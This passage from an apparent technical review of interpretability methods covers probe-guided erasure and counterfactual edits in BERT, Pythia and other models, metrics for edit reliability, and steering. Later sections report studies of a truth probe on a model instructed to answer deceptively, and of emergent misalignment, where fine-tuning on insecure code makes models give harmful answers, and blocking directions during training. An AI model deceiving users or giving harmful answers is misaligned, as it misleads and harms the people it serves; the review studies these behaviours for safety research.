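|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy with the keys" | +3.0 ("locks") | +0.5 ("locks") | −2.0 ("lock") |
| "The boys with the keys" | −2.0 ("lock") | +0.5 ("locks") | +3.0 ("locks") |
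| Accuracy | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Erasure removes the information BERT used to distinguish the two sentences, so BERT predicts "locks" for both. That is still correct for the first sentence, although the margin has fallen by 2.5. Someone who checked only whether that answer changed would wrongly conclude that BERT hadn't used the subject's number. It is therefore better to measure the margin as well, and to test both values of the property.

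If erasing a property lowers accuracy more than erasing random directions does, the model probably relied on something in the removed directions, which could be the property itself or something correlated with it. The drop doesn't show how the model used that information, and a badly damaged hidden state could also lower accuracy to 50%.

Damage is a much less likely explanation for the 0% result, because researchers can predict which wrong answer the model will give after a counterfactual edit. Ravfogel and colleagues could also predict which sentences would be unaffected. But a successful edit shows only that the model responds to the new value. As with copied states, the edit might work through a pathway that is normally dormant. Erasure is a better test of whether the model depends on the original information, so the two kinds of edit are most useful together.

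An edit can have no effect because the model has another copy of the information, as with the redundant attention heads, or because the probe missed the encoding that the model uses. In *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček (2023) found an example by comparing reflection with copying. Their sentences had the form "This short boy definitely admires the firefighter", and probes could read the subject's number from the hidden state of every word, including "firefighter".

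They masked the verb and edited one word's hidden state at a time, either reflecting it across the probe's boundary or replacing it with the state of the corresponding word in the matching sentence about "these short boys". Neither edit had any effect at "short", "the" or "firefighter", so BERT apparently didn't use the number information there. Editing "this" or the masked verb in either way led BERT to choose the wrong verb form.

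Copying the hidden state at the subject had a strong effect, but reflecting it had almost none. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the probe found a different encoding from the one BERT uses, or that reflection works poorly on nouns that BERT splits into several tokens. If they had used only reflection, they might have concluded that BERT does not use the subject noun's number to predict the verb.

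## Checking that an edit changed only its target

If an edit leaves the property in place and the model's answer stays the same, researchers may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the property. If the edit damages other information and performance falls, they may wrongly conclude that the model uses the property. A single edit can both leave the property in place and damage other information.

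### How a perfect probe can find the wrong direction

A probe that guides an edit may rely on more than the intended property. For example, a probe for the subject's number can gain accuracy by using the number of the nearest noun, because the two are correlated. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that a probe may use a correlated feature even when doing so doesn't improve its accuracy.

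A linear probe can be trained to maximise the margin, the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training example. Such a probe will provably use a feature other than its target if that feature also separates the labels among the examples closest to the boundary.

Suppose each hidden state has two coordinates. The first encodes the grammatical number of the subject and the second encodes that of the nearest noun, with positive values for singular.

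| Sentence | Hidden state | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| "The boy with the key" | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| "The boy with the keys" | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| "The boys with the keys" | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| "The boys with the key" | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The first number alone separates singular from plural subjects perfectly, with a margin of 1. A probe that gives both numbers equal weight is just as accurate and has a margin of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, the largest possible. Training therefore leads to the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and erasing that direction gives the last column.

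The first and third sentences now have the same hidden state, so information about both nouns is gone. The subject's number is still readable in the other two sentences. A second round of iterative nullspace projection would remove the remaining direction and leave every state at (0, 0).

To see whether this happens in practice, Kumar and colleagues erased properties that a classifier had no reason to use. In one experiment, RoBERTa had to decide whether one MultiNLI sentence contradicts another, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never", which are more common in contradictions. They trained the classifier on examples that either all contained negation words or all lacked them, and then froze it. They then erased negation from its hidden states, using data in which negation and contradiction were correlated to different degrees.

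When the two labels were uncorrelated, the classifier still did better than chance after 20 rounds of erasure. At every other level of correlation, including one where the labels agreed in only 60% of examples, its accuracy fell to chance. Under amnesic probing, this drop would count as evidence that the classifier used negation. Erasing random directions for comparison wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the correlation lines up the probe's directions with features the task needs, and random directions are unlikely to line up with them.

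The classifier may have used negation even though it was meant not to, which could explain some of the drop. As with the past-tense training data, keeping a property constant doesn't teach a network to ignore it. A second experiment is more convincing on this point, because the researchers could change the property in the text and observe the classifier's predictions. The task was to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the property was sentence length. Accuracy again fell to chance, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

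Stopping the erasure early didn't solve the problem. In the version where the labels agreed 80% of the time, changing a sentence's length already shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points in the round when accuracy began to drop. This shift was larger than before the erasure, so an edit meant to remove sentence length had made the classifier depend on it more.

### Measuring completeness and selectivity

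Canby and colleagues measure an edit's completeness and selectivity with validation probes, which are not used to make the edit. In their experiments on verb agreement, the target property was again the subject's number, and the other property was the number of a noun just before the verb.

They used 40% of their sentences to train the probes that guided the edits, 40% for the validation probes and 20% for testing. In the test sentences that had such a noun, it was plural after about 14% of singular subjects and 29% of plural ones, so the two properties were correlated. They dropped sentences from the validation probes' data until the properties were independent, but left the correlation in the editing probes' data because researchers can't always remove it in practice.

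The scores use the total variation distance between two probability distributions,

$$\delta(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_z \lvert P(z) - Q(z) \rvert$$

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Let $P$ be the validation probe's distribution for the intended property after the edit. For a counterfactual edit, the goal $P^*$ gives the new value a probability of 1, and

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \delta(P, P^*)$$

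For an erasure, the goal is a uniform distribution $U$ over the property's $k$ values:

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\, \delta(P, U)$$

The extra factor makes the score run from 0 to 1, since no distribution can be further than $1 - 1/k$ from the uniform one. For the other property, let $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ be the validation probe's distributions before and after the edit. Then

$$\text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\delta(Q_1, Q_0)}{m}$$

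where $m = 1 - \min_z Q_0(z)$ is the largest distance the edit could have caused. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, after averaging each over the test set:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2 \times \text{completeness} \times \text{selectivity}}{\text{completeness} + \text{selectivity}}$$

Here is an invented example, in which we try to reverse the subject's number in "the boy with the keys":

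- After the edit, the validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 for the subject. The goal is 1, so the distance is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1$ and completeness is 0.9.
- For the noun before the verb, the probability of "plural" falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The distance is 0.3 and $m = 1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, so selectivity is $1 - 0.3/0.8 = 0.625$.
- Reliability is $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.625 / 1.525 \approx 0.74$.

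If we had tried to erase the subject's number and the probe still gave "singular" a probability of 0.7, the distance from uniform would be 0.2 and completeness would be $1 - 2 \times 0.2 = 0.6$.

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity and almost no completeness, so the arithmetic mean of the two scores would be about 0.5, but its reliability is close to 0.

### Which edits were most reliable

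Canby and colleagues compared six edits at the masked verb in BERT's final layer, where the validation probes were 97.3% accurate for the subject and 94.4% for the other noun. They tried each edit at many strengths and reported the strength with the highest reliability.

| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (linear, counterfactual) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
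| FGSM (nonlinear probe's gradient, one step) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack (several gradient and search methods) | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD (nonlinear probe's gradient, many steps) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Iterative nullspace projection (linear erasure) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (linear erasure) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The erasures did little damage to the other noun's number but left much of the subject's number in place. AlterRep worked best at a strength of $\alpha = 0.1$, far below the $\alpha = 4$ that Ravfogel and colleagues used to study relative clauses. A stronger edit would not have been more complete.

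The apparent advantage of linear counterfactual edits in these results was specific to BERT. The first version of the study covered only BERT, and the published version adds GPT-2 and three Pythia models. In the final layer of the four added models, the gradient-based edits had a reliability of 0.92 to 0.98, compared with 0.43 to 0.72 for AlterRep and 0.11 to 0.84 for iterative nullspace projection. Even in BERT, AlterRep was the most reliable only in the last three layers.

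They also measured how the edits affected performance. Before editing, BERT chose the correct verb form 98.6% of the time, and more complete edits generally lowered this accuracy more. But in the smallest Pythia model, the gradient-based edits affected performance most at strengths beyond the most reliable one, where they were almost fully complete but less selective. Choosing the strength that harms performance most would therefore favour an edit that also damages other information.

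The ranking of methods by reliability can change between models. Khorasani and colleagues found that AlterRep was much more reliable than FGSM in Llama 3 8B but less reliable in Pythia 70M, where AlterRep scored 0.49 and FGSM scored 0.61. The quality of the editing probes may explain some of this variation, since they were only about 70% accurate on some tasks with Pythia 70M. Measuring reliability for each model, layer and property is safer than choosing a method because it did well elsewhere.

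Selectivity also depends on which other property the researchers check. For the CausalGym tasks, Khorasani and colleagues checked whether an edit changed information about the most recent preposition. On one task involving words like "himself" and "themselves", all four edits scored exactly 1 in both models, probably because the sentences hardly varied in their prepositions, leaving the edits nothing to disturb. In that case, a perfect score doesn't show whether the edits damaged anything else.

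Canby and colleagues also respond to earlier critics of these methods, including Kumar and colleagues. They argue that the critics tested whether a model could be fine-tuned to use an erased property, when the relevant question is whether the existing model uses the property. They add that the critics had studied only linear erasure.

The first point doesn't apply to the experiments with negation and sentence length, because Kumar and colleagues kept the classifier frozen. The second is fair, and the results for counterfactual edits show why it matters. Both linear erasures also had low completeness in BERT, which supports the critics' claim that these methods often fail to remove the property.

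### Training a new probe after the edit

Canby and colleagues never train their validation probes on edited states. *Refit the Probe* instead recommends training a new probe on the edited states. If the property is gone, the new probe should do no better than chance.

The study applied this check to small four-layer networks of five designs. The networks learned to compute parity, to keep track of a series of permutations, and to track how deeply brackets are nested. After the edit erased the one direction that a linear probe had used, a new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's in 58 of 60 training runs.

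Erasing the direction a probe uses can make the probe fail without removing the information from the hidden state. Suppose $y$ is +1 or −1 and the hidden state is $h = (y, y)$. If the probe uses only the first copy, erasing its direction gives $h' = (0, y)$. The old probe now fails, but a new one can read $y$ perfectly from the second copy. The model will also fail if its later layers use only the first copy, but it will be unaffected if they use only the second. Neither outcome shows whether the model needs $y$, because $h'$ still contains it.

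The example assumes that the probe ignores the second copy. Training the probe normally on these exact states would give both copies equal weight, and erasing the probe's direction would remove them both. In a real network, one copy is likely to be noisier. The probe would then give more weight to the cleaner copy, and erasing the probe's direction would leave some of the information behind.

In the same example, a fixed validation probe could mislead. If it relied on the first copy, its results would suggest that the erasure was complete, but if it relied on the second, they would show no change. Canby and colleagues defend fixed probes because a frozen network cannot learn where the remaining information is, but its later layers may already use the second copy. It makes sense to use both kinds of probe, since a new one shows whether any linearly readable information remains in the edited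 state, and a fixed one shows whether the original encoding changed.

Either check can be invalid if the probe and the edit use different hidden states, and some software makes this mistake easy. For Pythia, the last hidden state saved by a common library comes after a final normalisation step, but an edit to the last layer takes place before it. A probe trained on the saved state would therefore apply to a different vector from the one the researchers changed.

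### Comparing the damage with random directions

Repeated erasure can harm a network whatever the removed directions encode, so *Refit the Probe* compares the loss with that from the same number of random directions. It measures loss relative to chance:

$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}}$$

On a task where chance is 50%, a relative loss of 0.71 would reduce a perfect model to 64.5%.

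| Model and task | Directions erased | Loss, probe's directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, brackets | 32 of 128 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Small transformer, brackets | 100 of 128 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Pythia 160M, parity | 256 of 768 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Mamba 130M, parity | 256 of 768 | 0.89 | 0.013 |

As the first two rows show, removing 100 random directions destroyed much of the small transformer's performance, so the comparison at 32 directions is much more informative.

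The last two rows are for Pythia and Mamba, pretrained models fine-tuned on parity. Mamba is an alternative to the transformer that updates a running memory as it reads. Erasure caused far larger losses in these models than removing random directions did, although the losses varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.35 for Pythia and 0.19 for Mamba. Only 4 of the 16 erasures brought the probe down to chance within the limit of 256 directions, so the paper treats these losses as lower bounds on the loss from full linear erasure.

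In the parity task, the probe reads the same property the model has to output, so we should expect an effective erasure to hurt performance. The result is good evidence that repeated erasure can detect when a model uses a property, even if a single-direction edit misses it. It doesn't show that the properties a probe can read are usually important to a model.

Hidden states may also vary more or less along a random direction than along the probe's. For its single-direction edits, the study therefore included random directions with almost the same variance as the probe's. The relative loss from erasing them was never more than 0.004, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the damage from erasing the probe's direction.

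A random control is much less useful when an erasure removes only a few directions. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) found that removing a few random directions from a large hidden state consistently had no effect. If the erasure also has no effect, comparing it with the control doesn't help interpret the result.

They discovered this with inference examples in which two properties determine the right answer. Each example replaces a noun phrase with a more specific, more general or unrelated one. The answer depends on the relation between the two phrases and on whether the context is upward or downward monotone, the distinction that Jumelet and colleagues probed. In one version of RoBERTa, the researchers erased these properties from the last hidden state before the output classifier:

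| Erased property | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Change in task accuracy (from about 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between the phrases | 80.6% | 40.2% | +0.1 points |
| Type of context | 87.7% | 41.4% | −0.1 |
| Both together | 64.5% | 20.5% | +0.3 |
| The correct answer | 78.1% | 40.6% | −1.6 |

By the usual reasoning, the model uses neither of the properties that determine the answer. That could conceivably be true if it had found some other cue that works just as well, but the last row makes this explanation hard to accept. The researchers erased the correct answer itself, and the output classifier continued to give it almost as often as before. The information must still have been in the hidden state, in a form that the linear probes missed. (In another version of RoBERTa, the same edit lowered accuracy by 16.5 points.)

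Rozanova and colleagues attribute the problem to the small number of directions that the probes found in a very large hidden state. They propose doing the reverse, which is to keep only the probe's directions and measure how quickly performance recovers as more directions are added. They found this more informative, and the results matched what they expected from the task. However, this tests whether the probe's directions are sufficient for the task, and a model could do well with only those directions even if it normally relies on others.

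Better erasure methods can reduce the unintended damage. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) point out that iterative nullspace projection makes random changes to the hidden states, and they suggest replacing it with more targeted methods.

### What the checks can miss

A new linear probe can't detect a property that the network encodes only nonlinearly. *Refit the Probe* describes one Mamba network trained on parity. Removing 23 directions lowered the probe's accuracy to 51.4%, close to chance, but the network lost no accuracy. The edit was in the last layer, so the network must have got its answers from the edited state.

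Testing with nonlinear probes helps, but the paper cites work in which an edit that defeated one kind of nonlinear probe did not defeat another. A probe's failure after an edit is therefore evidence only about that type of probe.

An edit can also produce a hidden state unlike any the network would compute from real text. Erasure, for example, may put the state halfway between singular and plural, and the later layers were never trained to handle such a state. If performance falls, the cause may be the unfamiliar state rather than the missing information.

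Khorasani and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they gave a language model weighted averages of word vectors instead of individual word vectors. The model soon stopped producing fluent text, even when they hadn't edited its hidden states. A network may fail on an average of several states even if it can handle each of them separately.

Validation probes don't reliably detect edits that push a state outside its normal range, because the probes were trained only on ordinary states. Suppose the validation probe gives real plural subjects a score of about −4, which corresponds to a 98% probability of "plural". If an edit pushed the score to −40, the probability would be almost exactly 100%. The edit would therefore get a slightly higher completeness score, even though the edited state was far outside the normal range. A simple precaution is to compare the edited states with real states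 that have the new value, both along the edited direction and in overall distance. Even a component copied from a matched sentence may form a new combination with the rest of the state.

Finally, a validation probe may miss the same encodings as the probe that guided the edit. The two are trained on different sentences, but they predict the same labels from the same network's hidden states, so they are likely to find the same encoding. If that isn't the one the network uses, an edit could score highly on completeness without changing the encoding that the network uses. This may explain why BERT's choice of verb barely changed when Hanna and colleagues reflected the subject's hidden state across the probe's boundary.

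Gradient-based edits carry an additional risk because they use techniques designed to fool classifiers with small changes, and a change that fools one probe might also fool another. Canby and colleagues repeated their comparison with linear validation probes and got very similar results to those with nonlinear probes, so shared reliance on nonlinear encodings doesn't explain why the gradient-based edits did well. However, both types of probe could still miss the same encoding.

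## Why a direction that reads a property may not control behaviour

A linear probe's weights specify how to predict a property from a hidden state. Researchers who edit a hidden state along those weights assume that it also moves in that direction when the property changes. But it can move in a very different direction, even if the probe is perfectly accurate and nothing else correlates with the property.

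### Weights that cancel noise

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates,

$$h = (s + 5n,\; n)$$

where $s$ is the property (+1 for a singular subject, −1 for a plural one) and $n$ is a small amount of unrelated noise. Only the first coordinate depends on the property. The second is pure noise, but the same noise disturbs the first, so a probe can use the second coordinate to cancel it. With the weights $(1, -5)$, the probe's score is $(s + 5n) - 5n = s$, which is exactly right every time.

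Suppose the next layer reads only the first coordinate. A step of length 1 along the probe's weights moves that coordinate by $1/\sqrt{26} \approx 0.196$, while a step of length 1 along $(1, 0)$ moves it by 1. Most of the step along the probe's weights is in the second coordinate, which the next layer doesn't use.

Here are three ways of trying to turn a singular subject into a plural one, starting from $s = 1$ and $n = 0$:

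| Edit | New hidden state | Probe's score | What the next layer reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | +1 | 1 |
| Reflect across the probe's boundary | (0.92, 0.38) | −1 | 0.92 |
| Long step along the probe's weights | (−1, 10) | −51 | −1 |
| Step of length 2 along (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |

The reflection completely reverses the probe's score but moves the first coordinate less than 4% of the way to −1. This could be why reflecting the subject's hidden state had so little effect on BERT's choice of verb. The long step moves the first coordinate to −1 but pushes the second to 10, which is 100 standard deviations from its normal value if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

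Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give the general rule for a least-squares probe:

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} v$$

Here $w$ is the reading direction (the probe's weights), $v$ is the writing direction (how the hidden state moves when the property changes), and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. The formula assumes that everything else in the hidden state varies independently of the property. In the example, $v = (1, 0)$ and the formula gives $w = (1, -5)$. The two directions are guaranteed to match only if hidden states vary equally in every direction.

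The distinction comes from neuroimaging, where Haufe and colleagues (2014) called the reading direction a filter and the writing direction a pattern. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) describes the same effect in brain scans. A linear decoder can give a negative weight to a voxel (a small volume of brain tissue) that contains no information about the stimulus, because its noise correlates with the noise in a voxel that does. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) concludes that the direction of a linear model's weights depends largely on the interference the model has to cancel.

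The probe's direction also depends on regularisation, the penalty on large weights that many probes use. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 and a penalty of 0.1 times the squared length of the weights, the direction in our example changes from $(1, -5)$ to about $(1, -0.45)$. If the noise is Gaussian, the probe's accuracy only falls from 100% to about 99%, but a step of length 1 along the direction now moves the first coordinate by 0.91 instead of 0.196. Two probes with almost the same accuracy can therefore have very different effects when their directions are used to intervene on the model. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) also reports that probe weights are sensitive to regularisation and the random seed, especially with little data.

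### Differences of means

The simplest estimate of the writing direction is the difference between the average hidden states for the two values of the property. In the example, the noise averages out, so the averages are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and their difference points along $(1, 0)$. With the same Gaussian noise, this direction detects the property with about 98% accuracy, slightly worse than the probe's weights, but it is much better for controlling the model's behaviour.

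As Fel and colleagues point out, LEACE uses both directions. It measures the property along the reading direction and subtracts it along the writing direction. In the example, it turns $(s + 5n, n)$ into $(5n, n)$, which removes the property and leaves the noise unchanged. Projecting out the probe's weights instead would leave most of the property in the first coordinate. This is one reason the erasures in the previous section were incomplete.

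The difference of means also picks up other properties that differ between the two groups. Suppose the first coordinate encodes the number of the subject and the second encodes the number of the nearest noun, with +1 for singular and −1 for plural, and the two agree in 80% of sentences. The second coordinate then averages +0.6 for singular subjects and −0.6 for plural ones, so the difference of means points along $(1, 0.6)$, and an edit along it would change the encoded number of both nouns. A least-squares probe would find $(1, 0)$, because the first coordinate alone gives the subject's number exactly. Balanced data or matched pairs avoid this problem.

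Even a perfect estimate of the writing direction doesn't show how later layers use the property. If the next layer's response is a weighted sum $r^\top h$, a step of length 1 along a direction $d$ changes it by $r^\top d$. A layer with $r = (1, 0)$ responds much more to the difference of means than to the probe's weights. But a layer with $r = (1, -5)$, which cancels the noise, responds about five times as strongly to the probe's direction as to the difference of means. A layer with $r = (0, 1)$ doesn't respond to the property, but an edit along the probe's weights would still affect it. So the difference of means needn't always work better. In the comparison by Arora and colleagues, copying along probe directions had slightly larger effects than copying along differences of means.

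### Features of a truth probe

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a probe's direction into smaller parts and tested which of them affected a model's answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each hidden state from a large set of learned directions, called features, with only a few active at a time:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$$

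where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how active it is.

The researchers instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true or false. At layer 20, the probe separated true from false statements with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's, and again by how sensitive the margin between "True" and "False" was to the feature's activity. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but 88 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe were not among the 100 to which the margin was most sensitive.

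They then removed groups of features from the hidden state and counted how often the answer changed. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe-only features had a larger effect on the probe's score. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the changes didn't come from garbled output.

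The fairest comparison probably gives a smaller effect than 27%. When the researchers chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features changed 8.5%. The changes also went mostly one way. In one set of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues take this as a sign that the shared features provide evidence of truth, but features that only favour the word "True" could produce the same pattern.

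Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, more than removing the 16 shared features did, so the result also doesn't show that the direction had little effect on behaviour. Noise cancellation can't explain the result, because this probe's direction came from regressing hidden states on truth labels, which estimates a writing direction. The failure came from ranking features by alignment alone, which ignores how active each feature is. When the researchers chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, which takes activity into account, removing them changed 17.6% of answers.

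One study left out a logistic-regression probe because its weights were too unstable. The probe's training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% at every regularisation strength tested, but its top 30 features changed. The overlap between the top 30 with no regularisation and the top 30 at the strongest setting was 0.07, where 1 means identical lists. This evidence is limited to one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

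### Readable from early in training

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) compared reading and steering during training in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. At each of eight checkpoints, Xun trained a logistic probe to predict a target variable in four kinds of task. Xun then added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the hidden state at the probed layer and measured the change in the answer margin. Random directions of the same length served as controls.

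The probes scored at least 0.99 (where 0.5 is chance) from step 1,000 onwards in every model. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, steering had no detectable effect compared with steering along random directions. Of the other five effects, four were negative, all within the first 2,000 steps, and one was positive. Since about two of the 48 would cross the threshold by chance, these exceptions are only weak evidence that steering had an effect.

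Steering's failure at the start is unsurprising because the models couldn't do the tasks yet. At step 1,000, the 12-billion-parameter model's own answers scored 0.52. Steering also had no detectable effect on the finished model, which is more informative because that model's own answers scored 0.91.

One objection is that adding a vector of length 1 at a single layer is a very small edit. Xun replies that stronger edits had no more effect and that the random controls had the same length. But the paper doesn't list those strengths, and controls of the same length can't rule out that the edit was too weak to work in any direction. Neither kind of edit did much, since the average effect of steering never exceeded 0.016 on the answer margin, and in the largest model, random edits typically changed the margin by about 0.03.

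In the largest model, the typical component of the hidden state along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training. An edit of length 1 is therefore about 26 times the typical component at step 1,000 and about half of it at the end. But as the two-coordinate example shows, an edit can be large along the probe's direction and still barely change what the next layer reads.

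We therefore think the study is good evidence that accurate logistic probes don't always provide useful steering directions. It is much weaker evidence for Xun's conclusion that later layers use the variable less and less. To support that conclusion, the study would need to compare its edit with one known to work, such as copying the whole hidden state from a matched input, and ideally also with a difference-of-means edit at the same strength.

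### Results that depend on the model

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) used much stronger edits in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They studied relations such as "Paris is part of France" in five domains, including places, people and organisms. To change the answer from France to Germany, they subtracted a direction for France from the hidden state of "Paris" and added one for Germany. They scaled the edit to the hidden state's length and applied it at every layer. An edit succeeded if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France.

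They compared three sources of directions. One was the average hidden state of the places in each country, and another was the weights of a linear classifier. Their own method, linear hierarchical encoding, approximates how the model turns the hidden state of "Paris" into the later hidden state of "France", then reverses this calculation to find a direction at "Paris". Averaged over the five domains, the results were:

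| Model | Averages: read / steered | Classifier: read / steered | Hierarchical encoding: read / steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51% / 20% | 64% / 37% | 84% / 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% / 16% | 55% / 35% | 75% / 56% |
| Qwen3 8B | 55% / 24% | 61% / 29% | 81% / 47% |
| Qwen3 14B | 46% / 31% | 58% / 23% | 74% / 35% |

Edits using random directions of the same length as the hierarchical ones succeeded at most 1.4% of the time. Hierarchical encoding read the relation about equally well in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, but steered Llama much more successfully. The difference was greatest for organisms. On examples that all the models answered correctly, hierarchical encoding read 75% of the relations in Llama and 80% in Qwen, but the edits succeeded 53% of the time in Llama and only 12% in Qwen.

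Steering with classifier weights worked better than steering with averages in three of the models and worse in Qwen3 14B, so neither was reliably better. Hierarchical encoding may have done best because it uses the model's gradients, which contain information about how later layers respond.

Success also depended heavily on which layers were edited. In Llama 3.1 8B, hierarchical edits succeeded 56% of the time at every layer together, 40% at layers 1–10, 4% at layers 12–21 and 0.2% at layers 21–30. By the later layers, the model had probably already passed the information on to other tokens. This strengthens the objection to Xun's single-layer edits, since a probe can score highly at a layer where an edit comes too late to change the answer.

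Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found that a difference of means can also be readable without being useful for controlling behaviour. They studied BAGEL, a model whose separate pathways for understanding and generating images share one language model. For each pathway, they calculated the difference between the average hidden states for text and for images, then removed that direction while the model solved text-only problems.

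Removing the generation direction lowered accuracy on spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than on logic tasks. Removing the understanding direction had no such selective effect, although a probe restricted to that direction was 73% accurate, clearly better than probes on random directions. But the generation direction wasn't specific to spatial reasoning, because removing it also lowered accuracy on a set of maths word problems by 53.6 points.

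A component's size was a poor guide to its influence. In another model, Chameleon-7B, the direction accounted for only 0.14% of the hidden state's squared length after subtracting the average state, but removing it lowered accuracy on a navigation task by 27.6 points. BAGEL's generation direction accounted for about half the squared length, but most of this was an offset that was the same for every input. Without the offset, its share was 0.4% to 3.2%. Xun's measure of the component along the probe's direction would also include any such offset, so its growth during training doesn't necessarily mean the models were encoding the variable more strongly.

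The effect of removing a direction can also depend on which inputs were averaged to calculate it. In Chameleon-30B, removing directions calculated from the embedding table or from artificial image tokens had no selective effect. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the direction by passing real images through the model, removing it lowered accuracy on the spatial task by 33.2 points more than on the logic task.

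## Holding a representation fixed while the training data change

Editing a trained network can show that a direction in its representations affects its answers, but not that a change to the training data acted through that direction. Researchers can test for this by blocking the direction while the network trains on the changed data. If the changed data alter the network's behaviour without the block but not with it, the direction was probably involved.

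Most experiments of this kind study emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and the models began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the code alone can't explain the harmful answers.

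### Removing a direction during training

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on this code with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small addition to each weight matrix. They used models that had already become misaligned to estimate a direction associated with the harmful answers. They then trained new models while projecting this direction out of the hidden states in the later layers, and switched the projection off for testing.

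| Training data | Direction removed during training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | None | 0.0% |
| Insecure code | None | 4.75% |
| Insecure code | Random | 4.4% |
| Insecure code | Misalignment direction | 1.6% |

Removing the misalignment direction prevented $(4.4 - 1.6)/4.4 \approx 64\%$ of the effect seen when a random direction was removed. The difference is only about 22 answers in 800, but the same pattern appeared in all three training runs. The models still learned most of the narrow skill, with 8.0% of their code judged insecure compared with 10.4% for the random control.

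This 64% differs from the mediated effect defined earlier, which changes only the representation, because here the rest of the model trains with the direction blocked and can adapt. The experiment measures how much of the misalignment still arises when training can't use the direction. If the model compensates by using something else, the figure will understate how much the direction contributes in an ordinary run.

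The method itself is older. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced it in 2025 as concept ablation fine-tuning. They found candidate directions with principal component analysis (PCA) or a sparse autoencoder, identified those related to the unwanted behaviour, and projected them out during training. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* gives their results for a 32-billion-parameter coding model alongside an ordinary fine-tune:

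| Training on insecure code | Misaligned answers | Insecure code on held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No block | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| PCA directions removed | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Autoencoder directions removed | 2.4% | 87.3% |

The unrestricted model wrote insecure code 39.9% of the time, so the model with the PCA block learned about 83% as much. Drake and Eberstadt cite a roughly sixfold reduction in misalignment for a second model, Mistral Small 24B.

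The method did less well on other data. The same paper also tested a variant in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, blocking directions taken from the weight changes of an earlier fine-tune. When the model was fine-tuned on bad medical advice, the block cut misaligned answers from 2.7% to 1.3%. When it was fine-tuned on financial advice from mostly right-leaning Reddit posts, the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics rose by 13.7 percentage points without the block and 12.3 with it. The chosen directions may have carried little of the political change, or the method may have chosen the wrong ones.

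### When the block also prevents the intended learning

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) chose the directions before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same responses twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the responses were identical, any difference in the hidden states came from the description of the speaker. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects, and Nadaf used them to define a subspace, a small set of directions.

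Fine-tuning on bad advice normally made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf projected out the subspace throughout training, the rate was 0.0%. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size instead gave a rate of 27.5%.

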